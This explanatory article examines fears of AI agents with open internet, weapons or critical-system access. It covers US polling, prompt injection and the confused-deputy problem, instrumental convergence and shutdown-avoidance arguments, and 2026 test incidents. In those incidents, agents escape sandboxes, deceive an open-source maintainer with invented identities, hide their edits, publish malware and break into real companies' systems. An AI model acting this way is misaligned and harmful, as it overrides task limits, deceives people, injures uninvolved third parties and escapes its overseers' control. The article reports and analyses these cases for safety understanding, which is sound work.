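# Fears of harm from AI with open internet access or control of weapons and critical systems

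## What do people fear, and how common is the fear?

Many people fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do serious harm if somebody connects it to the open internet, to weapons, or to the systems that supply power and water. Mathematicians and film-makers described this danger decades ago, before any machine could have justified the fear. It came back as a practical question once companies began to sell AI that can act on other computers as well as answer questions.

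The fear is that an AI will be capable enough to do damage, have access to powerful tools, and face no effective limits. The harm requires all three conditions at once. A very capable model on a computer with no connections can only produce text. A simple program that controls a missile is also dangerous, but engineers have dealt with faults in such programs for as long as they have built automatic machinery. A capable model with wide access could run for years without incident if someone reliably stops its bad actions before they take effect. So two people who say they are afraid of AI with access to weapons can mean different things, since one may distrust the AI and the other the people who supervise it.

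The claim does not specify why an AI would take a harmful action. The AI might make a mistake, follow a malicious user's directions, or pursue something its makers never intended.

### How a model comes to act

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. By itself, it can affect the world only by influencing the people who read its output. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends.

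A program around the model gives it a task and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to affect something outside itself, such as by sending an email or running a program. The model replies with a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This continues until the model reports that it has finished, the time or money runs out, or a person steps in. Nobody has to check each step, and an agent on a long job may take hundreds of steps between human checks. But the model can act on the outside world only through these requests, which pass through ordinary software where somebody can, in principle, inspect or refuse them.

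Suppose a water company uses an agent to help run its pumping stations, and one valve should stay shut. Whether the agent can open it depends first on ability, which here means whether the model can write a correct command for that make of valve. It also depends on access, meaning the systems and information an agent can reach. This agent would need a network connection to the valve's controller, the small computer that drives the motor, and the password. The third requirement is actuation, the power to change something in the world, directly or through a connected system. If an engineer has set the controller to report pressures and ignore commands from the office network, an agent with both ability and access still can't open the valve. It is easier to overlook that an agent with no path to the controller may still be able to edit the maintenance schedule. If the controller takes its commands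 from that schedule every night, the agent can open the valve by changing the schedule.

A critical system is one whose failure endangers lives or essential services, such as a waterworks, power grid, hospital or payment network. There are two broad ways to keep an AI agent at a waterworks from opening a valve that should stay shut. One is capability gating, in which a developer withholds an AI ability, or a model that has it, until someone meets stated conditions on safety or on who the user is. The water company would not get the more able model until then. The other is limited actuation, which leaves the model as it is but restricts the actions it can carry out. Much of this is ordinary security practice. The company can follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program or person only the permissions the current task needs, so an agent writing a pressure report can read the gauges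 and do nothing else. It can also test the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, or require human authorization, so that a person must approve each movement of the valve before it happens.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, the company could tell the agent to cut the electricity bill, and the agent could open the valve because an empty reservoir needs no pumping. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. An example could be a line in a supplier's invoice with an instruction to open the valve.

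### Early versions of the fear

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He disputed the claim that a machine can never exceed its maker, pointing out that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already learned to beat Samuel. He worried most that a machine may act so fast that it finishes before its owners understand what it is doing. He argued that they must therefore be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. He warned that a machine that learns from war games would pursue victory as the game scores it, and might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener more or less took ability and access for granted, and attacked the belief that a person will be able to step in.

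Film-makers imagined computers with access to nuclear weapons. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it, which also means that nobody can switch it off. *WarGames* (1983) is closer to the present fear because it involves a network. When too many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a drill, the Air Force replaces them with a computer. A teenager reaches that computer over a telephone line, thinks he has found a games company, and starts a game of nuclear war. The computer plays to win and searches for the real launch codes.

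The film influenced policy. Ronald Reagan watched it the weekend it opened and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anyone could really break into the military's computers like that. The general looked into it and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016).

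### What the public tells pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about these fears many times in 2026, most often about weapons. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic prompted those questions, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults online on February 25, 2026, for its *Flash Survey* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that tends to argue for light regulation of technology, commissioned the survey. Of the respondents, 75% said AI is "not yet reliable enough" for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight, and 79% wanted a human to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers.

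The 75% figure concerns only reliability, and because of the word "yet", respondents could agree while expecting the machines to become good enough. Most respondents supported at least researching AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% would develop and deploy them, but another 49% would research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even the research. The same people also rated six worrying uses of AI. For weapons that select and fire on targets with no human involved, 54% were "very concerned". The share was between 53% and 56% for each of the other five uses, which covered matters such as misinformation and online tracking. Such similar answers look more like general unease about AI than a considered view of autonomous weapons. Also, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute that prompted the survey.

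Nine days later, from March 6 to 8, the same firm surveyed a new sample of 2,200 adults for a different client, Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 55% strongly agreed and 20% somewhat agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to" AI systems, while 11% disagreed. When asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill someone in war, with no human making the final call, 57% were against and 29% were in favor. Most also supported a rule that a human operator must approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill, 53% strongly and 20% somewhat.

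Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that sponsored the poll, had taken a side. Its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic when *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) announced the results. The February poll is evidence that the group did not simply pay for the answer it wanted, because a sponsor with quite different leanings got much the same result. However, the same firm ran both polls using similar methods.

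The wording still matters a good deal. Later in March, during the war with Iran, Fox News asked registered voters who should make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, and 93% chose a human while 7% chose AI systems alone. That 7% is far below the 29% who, two weeks earlier, would let AI weapons decide by themselves. The word "ever" in the earlier question probably explains part of the gap, since a person who can imagine one acceptable case, such as shooting down an incoming missile, can answer yes. The Fox question also offered two options and no visible middle one. In the same Fox poll, nearly two-thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons and about four in ten were comfortable. Since only 7% would leave the final decision to AI, roughly three voters in ten are comfortable with autonomous weapons but want a human to make that decision.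 They may be thinking of weapons that are less autonomous than the name suggests.

Opposition is lower when the AI only selects the target. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same week in March, found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 69% to 24%. Gallup also found the country divided on whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons at all.

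People seem to object to AI having the final say over someone's life, not only to its control of weapons. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the largest survey of the year, surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 about five civilian decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of them without human supervision, close to the 7% that Fox found for lethal strikes. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of these decisions entirely. Even among people who use AI every day, 48% said they were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the figures are less reliable than the sample size implies, even with quotas and weights to match the population.

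Some pollsters have asked about losing control of AI without naming anything it might control. In *AI Toplines* (2026), from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter rules, 84% of likely voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. The question combines two claims, so respondents who wanted Congress to act on AI for any other reason also had cause to agree. In addition, 86% supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Both items asked for agreement with a statement and gave no argument against it. When AIPI described government safety testing of AI models and gave arguments for and against it, 59% were in favor. That question covers a different subject, so the lower figure doesn't prove that one-sided wording raised the others, but it is a reason to treat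 the figures in the eighties as upper limits.

Independent pollsters found a milder form of the same concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. This poll chose its respondents at random, so it is better evidence than most of the others. Among national surveys, a question from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, came closest to two of the fear's three parts, ability and the missing limit, but it left out access. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if developers built it without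 proper safeguards.

In the Fox News poll, 66% were concerned about AI, the same share as for the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb, while 86% were concerned about inflation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters lean toward economic disruption as a greater worry than AI slipping out of human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September follow-up to the March release of the same title, found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival. But one of the university's computer scientists, commenting on the results, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt one another. Limiting what AI does by itself would not address that fear.

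None of these polls asked about exactly this fear. The table lists who paid for the main polls and what the AI in their questions could act on.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 and US sample | Sponsor | What the AI could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | February 25; 1,976 adults | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Weapons; surveillance |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | The group itself | Weapons; surveillance |
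| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | The university | Military targeting; surveillance |
| Fox News | March 20–23; 1,001 registered voters | The broadcaster | Weapons |
| AIPI | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters | The institute itself | Mostly unspecified |
| Rutgers | July 5–August 1; 5,154 adults | University project | Hiring, loans, admissions, parole, medical priority |
| Labow | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Associated Press and NORC | Unspecified |

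The last column includes nothing about open internet access, power or water. One AIPI question mentions critical infrastructure, in a list of risks that a government review of new models might look for. In that question, 69% preferred such reviews to a policy of helping American companies move fast. This shows support for checking models, but it is little evidence of what people think an AI would do to a power station. All the samples are American, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fear is elsewhere.

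### What national security professionals think

A survey of specialists came closer to measuring these fears. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security, 87% of them current or former US government staff. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that they sent 350 invitations through professional networks, took suggestions for further names, and offered $150 for a completed survey. They warn that people who already care about AI risk may be overrepresented. The percentages describe only these 111 people and should not be treated as estimates for the whole profession.

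The respondents were nearly unanimous on nuclear weapons. Given a list of possible red lines, 96% endorsed requiring humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% would bar AI from autonomously controlling nuclear command, control and communications, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. Fewer would ban autonomous cyber operations (67%) or lethal action without human authorization (56%). The last figure is well below what the public polls found, which may surprise anyone who expects insiders to be more alarmed. Part of the difference must come from the format, since people endorse fewer items when choosing from a list than when asked about each one separately. But some of these respondents have planned military operations, and they may be thinking of defensive systems that have to fire faster than a person can decide.

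The professionals shared the public's ranking of dangers. Among them, 72% placed hostile actors misusing AI in their top three threats, and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, which mostly shows that the group has no common view. On its web page for the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology misreported the 33% figure as the share of respondents who expected such a loss of control.

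Smaller groups answered optional sections in their own fields. Of the 42 who took the nuclear section, half thought the risks of bringing current or near-term AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, 21% were positive, and the rest were neutral or mixed. The question closest to the whole fear was in another section, which 42 people answered, most of them cybersecurity experts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described an AI acting in cyberspace beyond its intended scope and asked how confident the experts were that its operators could regain control. Nobody was highly confident, about 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48% (about twenty people), said it "depends entirely on implementation", meaning the limits built in beforehand. They all answered before late July and August 2026, when several developers disclosed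 that their models had broken out of test environments and acted on real systems.

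## How could access turn into harm?

An agent with access can do harm by mistake, or because a person misuses or hijacks it. It can also do harm by pursuing its task past limits its users took for granted, or by entering a feedback loop with other automated systems. These causes overlap, and an investigator may struggle to tell them apart afterwards. But a remedy for one may not help with another, and can make it worse. For example, training an agent to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to a person with bad intentions.

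### Honest mistakes

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a near miss. An agent was working on one of the company's cloud machines when its file searches got stuck and every new command hung. Apparently to clear the jam, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on that machine, whether or not it was related to the problem. The command timed out and never ran. This happened while OpenAI was replaying earlier sessions to test a new monitoring system, and the monitor missed it. OpenAI rated the incident low severity, which seems fair for a research machine. On a computer that also controls a water company's pumps, the same mistake could have stopped the pumps.

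Such mistakes can do more damage when an agent has more tools than the job needs. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) finds risks even when agents are assumed to be "benign but fallible." He built a small agent on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and gave it five tools. One task required only reading and writing files, but in four runs out of ten the agent used a tool that can run any command on the computer. Goel designed the scenario to bring out this behavior and ran it only ten times, so 40% is a poor guide to how often agents do this at work. Still, an agent may use a broad permission simply because it is available.

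### Misuse, hijacking and the confused deputy

A person who wants to do harm can tell an agent to do it. The agent adds skill and persistence to the access that person already has, and it may also give them more access. Goel describes a company agent with wide permissions, which employees can ask for files they aren't allowed to open.

Prompt injection lets an attacker hijack an agent without an account or password. Suppose the water company's agent pays bills as well as running pumps, and an attacker emails it the invoice with the planted line about the valve. The agent reads the invoice to pay it, so the line becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. The model follows the line and requests the command to open the valve. The surrounding program sends the command to the valve's controller with the company's own password. The controller accepts the password, as it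 was designed to, and the valve opens.

Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its home folder so that it could record statistics there, and the billing records were in the same folder. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

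Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not mark which one a given request relied on. He proposed replacing file names with a kind of key that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer with no key to the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection can be fixed as neatly as SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a command into a box meant for, say, a name. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the name separately, in a form that the database never treats as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the material it has to read, such as an invoice, as one run of text,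 and predicts what comes next. David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of an agent can use any of the agent's tools. In Goel's experiment, the agent followed planted instructions in nine runs out of ten.

### Pursuing a task past its limits

OpenAI also describes an agent that got around a limit to finish its task. The company had a model work on a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in the fewest steps, and told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The model found a better training method but then followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had designed the sandbox to block outside connections, and earlier models had given up when blocked. This one kept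 trying for an hour, got out, and posted its result. Other participants found the result useful, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to hurt anyone.

The theory behind this worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains it with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its play, and to resist anyone who wants to give it a different goal. It would have these reasons even if nobody had programmed it to want survival or wealth. Omohundro allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

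Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the further premises needed to get from "this would be useful" to "the agent will do it, and that is dangerous". They are that the agent has goals and chooses effective means to them, that high intelligence does not by itself guarantee good goals (which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis), and that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release an agent, that training has removed the unwanted tendency. For a catastrophe, the agent must also be capable enough to succeed, or to do great damage in trying. Tarsney does not defend all of these premises, and he thinks it unclear whether the one about training will prove true.

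Tarsney tests the core claim mathematically. His model gives an agent random goals and counts it as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of possible results. If one option keeps open everything that another does and more, the agent is at least as likely to take it as the other. But many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or boost one to a 25% chance and leave each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out, while an agent that likes only one will boost it, because a 25% chance is better than an 11% chance. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney concludes that the theory may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the strongest can't get anything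 like absolute power and seeking it is risky, but that it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-total control.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random desires and finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping those desires unchanged. Thorstad (2026) is more doubtful in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments fail to establish that agents would do so.

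Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). It implies that, for most goals, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a dead end that rules out every other option. Thorstad replaces the dead end with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. By the theorem's counting, most agents would then choose to enter the network. So either this simple change removes the danger, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

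This is a good reply to the claim that AI will try to take over the world, but it does less to address the fear about access, because an agent can do serious damage by getting around one block to finish a task. The GitHub case also seems to weaken one of Thorstad's reasons for optimism. He asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to one question is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after working alone for hours. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so some cases of agents overstepping their limits may come from forgetting and have little to do with seeking power.

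### Systems that react to one another

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. Both used simple programs to set their prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, to be slightly cheaper, while the competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the cheaper one. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached nearly $24 million before anyone stepped in. Either seller could have tested its own program alone for months without finding the fault, because prices spiraled only when the two programs responded to each other.

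The same thing could happen with agents that control equipment. Suppose twenty water companies each tell an agent to run the pumps when electricity is cheap. The price dips, and all twenty agents start their pumps within seconds. Demand jumps and the price rises, so they all stop. Demand then drops, the price falls, and the pumps restart. Every agent is doing what its owner asked, but grid operators have to cope with a load that keeps swinging. Language models playing rival governments in simulated crises have also escalated against one another.

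### Why access matters to every cause

None of these causes is new. Clerks make mistakes and fall for forged letters, ambitious employees ignore rules, and traders panic together. Wide access lets an agent do the same things faster and in more places. An agent can carry out dozens of actions while a person reads about one of them, so the harm may be done before anybody can step in. One model may also work for thousands of customers, and a sentence that fools one copy will probably fool the others, whereas human staff at different companies rarely all make the same mistake at the same time.

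Some actions also can't be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting submissions cited it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The information was harmless, but nobody could have recalled a leaked password or a patient's records either.

Systems also differ in how tightly their parts are coupled. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "tight coupling" for systems with so little slack that a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. A bookshop is loosely coupled, so an absurd price can sit on its web page for days without hurting anyone. A power grid must match supply to demand from second to second, so a bad command has immediate consequences.

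### An illustrative sum

A rough estimate of the harm from an agent is the product of four numbers: how many actions it takes, how likely each one is to be harmful, what share of the harmful ones reviewers miss, and how much damage each missed one does. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, it would do something harmful every ten days on average without review. Reviewers who catch nine in ten harmful actions would reduce that to one every hundred days. But if a thousand companies used the same agent with the same quality of review, about ten harmful actions a day would get past reviewers.

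Read-only access lets the agent look at information but change nothing. The agent goes wrong as often as before, but it does less damage because it can't control equipment. The harm that remains is more like a leaked document or a misleading report. If a harmful act costs $500,000 when the agent can move equipment and $5,000 when it can only read, then with review in place, read-only access lowers the expected cost from $5,000 a day to $50.

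All these figures are invented, and a more serious problem is that the calculation assumes harmful acts occur at random. That is a fair approximation for honest mistakes, but not for an agent seeking a harmful route or an attacker steering one. Both can keep trying after a failure. If each attempt to get past a barrier has one chance in 1,000 of working, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. It will also tend to get through where the reviewers are weakest, so their success in catching random errors is little guide to how well they would stop it.

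Unintentional mistakes can cluster, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same input. Expected harm doesn't show how bad the worst case could be, since a hundred small leaks can have the same expected harm as a small chance of a flooded town. Adding up the expected harm of individual actions can also miss the harm they do in combination. OpenAI warns that every step of a long job can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. On the other hand, the total can overstate the net harm, because it leaves out the harm the agent prevents and the mistakes people would have made in its place.

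### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence is a means to whatever goal an agent has, and no more creates a drive for power than horns do. Humans link the two, they wrote, because intelligence helped our ancestors win status. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct. Not all intelligent animals seek dominance either. Male elephants fight for it, but the females, which are just as clever, live in cooperative groups.

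LeCun has kept to this view. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compared future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than their supervisor, and said "we will still be their boss". In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

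His argument answers the fear, familiar from films, that AI will want to dominate, but it does not answer Omohundro's. Omohundro's chess robot has no drive to dominate and resists shutdown only because it can't play chess while it is off. The sandbox explanation is true but incomplete, because OpenAI's earlier models failed to find a way out and gave up. A weakness in a sandbox matters much more once a model is persistent enough to find it.

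In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations will want to see a system perform reliably in less important jobs first. They also argue that safety depends mostly on how people deploy a model, since a model often lacks the context to distinguish innocent requests from harmful ones, such as a request for a marketing email from one for a fraudulent email. They would therefore rely on familiar engineering safeguards, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it and cutting it off automatically, without first settling whether a future AI might seek power.

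Three of the four causes require no hostile motive, and in the fourth the motive is a person's. So even if LeCun is entirely right about domination, the water company still has reason to worry about its valve. He and Zador accept part of this, listing "failures in life-critical applications" and weaponization by bad actors among the real risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of it, and they disagree with the worried side mainly about whether ordinary precautions will be enough and whether people will take them in time.

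LeCun's optimism carries a similar condition. He said in Seoul in October that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The database attack that David C compares with prompt injection is a useful precedent. Programmers brought it under control with ordinary engineering, and it is now rare on websites, but this happened only after a decade of break-ins and leaked data. They also had a complete fix available, which nobody yet has for prompt injection.

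## What have AI agents done with open internet access?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave AI agents open internet access, and some of them used it against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI is a government body that checks advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, is the main account of what happened.

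### Tests with the internet left on

The agents were playing capture the flag, a standard cybersecurity exercise. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a simulated network, and the player has to break in and find it. AISI wanted to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, so it ran seven models on both, for a total of 122 runs. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which block hacking by public users, because the filters would have hidden what the models can do. Both choices were common practice.

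Most runs went as planned, but in 10 runs AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent rather than separate incidents.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to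 work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left for them.

People stopped the attempt. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The agents used a connection that AISI had given them and never broke out of their sandbox.

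AISI lists several causes. The agents were persistent and kept looking for another route when one failed. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The agents had far broader internet access than they needed to download tools. Nobody had built live monitoring for these runs. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because AISI had not thought a model with safety training would need to be told. Some agents overstepped even in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompt does not explain every case.

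Models overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that rate is a very poor guide to ordinary use because it is an average over the mix of models AISI was testing. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. With more runs of Mythos 5, the average would probably have been higher.

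Even the 21% rate for Mythos 5 is imprecise. If its 43 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. They may not have been, since some agents picked up what others had left. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, too few to rule out the same behavior. Most importantly, ordinary users don't ask for a break-in, with the filters off, on a task that may look impossible. The rate in ordinary use is presumably far lower, but there are vastly more runs, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings.

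### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic had meant to keep its own agents off the internet. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

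These were also capture-the-flag exercises with the cyber filters off. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Axios later corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that the models had not "escaped".

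In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, the model recognized that the company was real but assumed it must be part of the exercise. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new software to check it. One of them leaked its credentials when it ran the software, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The agent had earlier spent much of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to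 pay for a phone number. Anthropic said that a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer an exercise.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it worked out that the target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model carried on in most replays.

Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read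 one person's private information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's was one in 12. AISI's rate was nearly two thousand times higher, even though the filters were off in both sets of tests and Claude models did most of the damage in both. One reason is that Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, including those in which it may never have tried. Anyone who wants a single number for how often agents misbehave online will have to specify the model, the task and what counts as a run.

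Meta disclosed a similar mistake, in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model then exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

### Anthropic's second look

In July, Anthropic judged its cases to be closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing both an operational failure and two problems in the models, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On September 9, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

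The two problems are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

The evidence for biased reasoning in the PyPI case is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received from its actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for about 1% during the incident. It could evidently recognize the real internet but mostly failed to while it had a task to finish. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the malicious software.

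Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to the plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same as before. When the data included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

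Reminding the model of the task's limits helped only briefly. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A run of this length can involve nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence of instructions at the start may have little effect by the end.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. More proof that the company was real made no difference, as the model already believed it was. The model acted against the target in about 69% of replays. That fell to 23% with a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm note from the operator. The model's main mistake seems to have been about whether it had permission.

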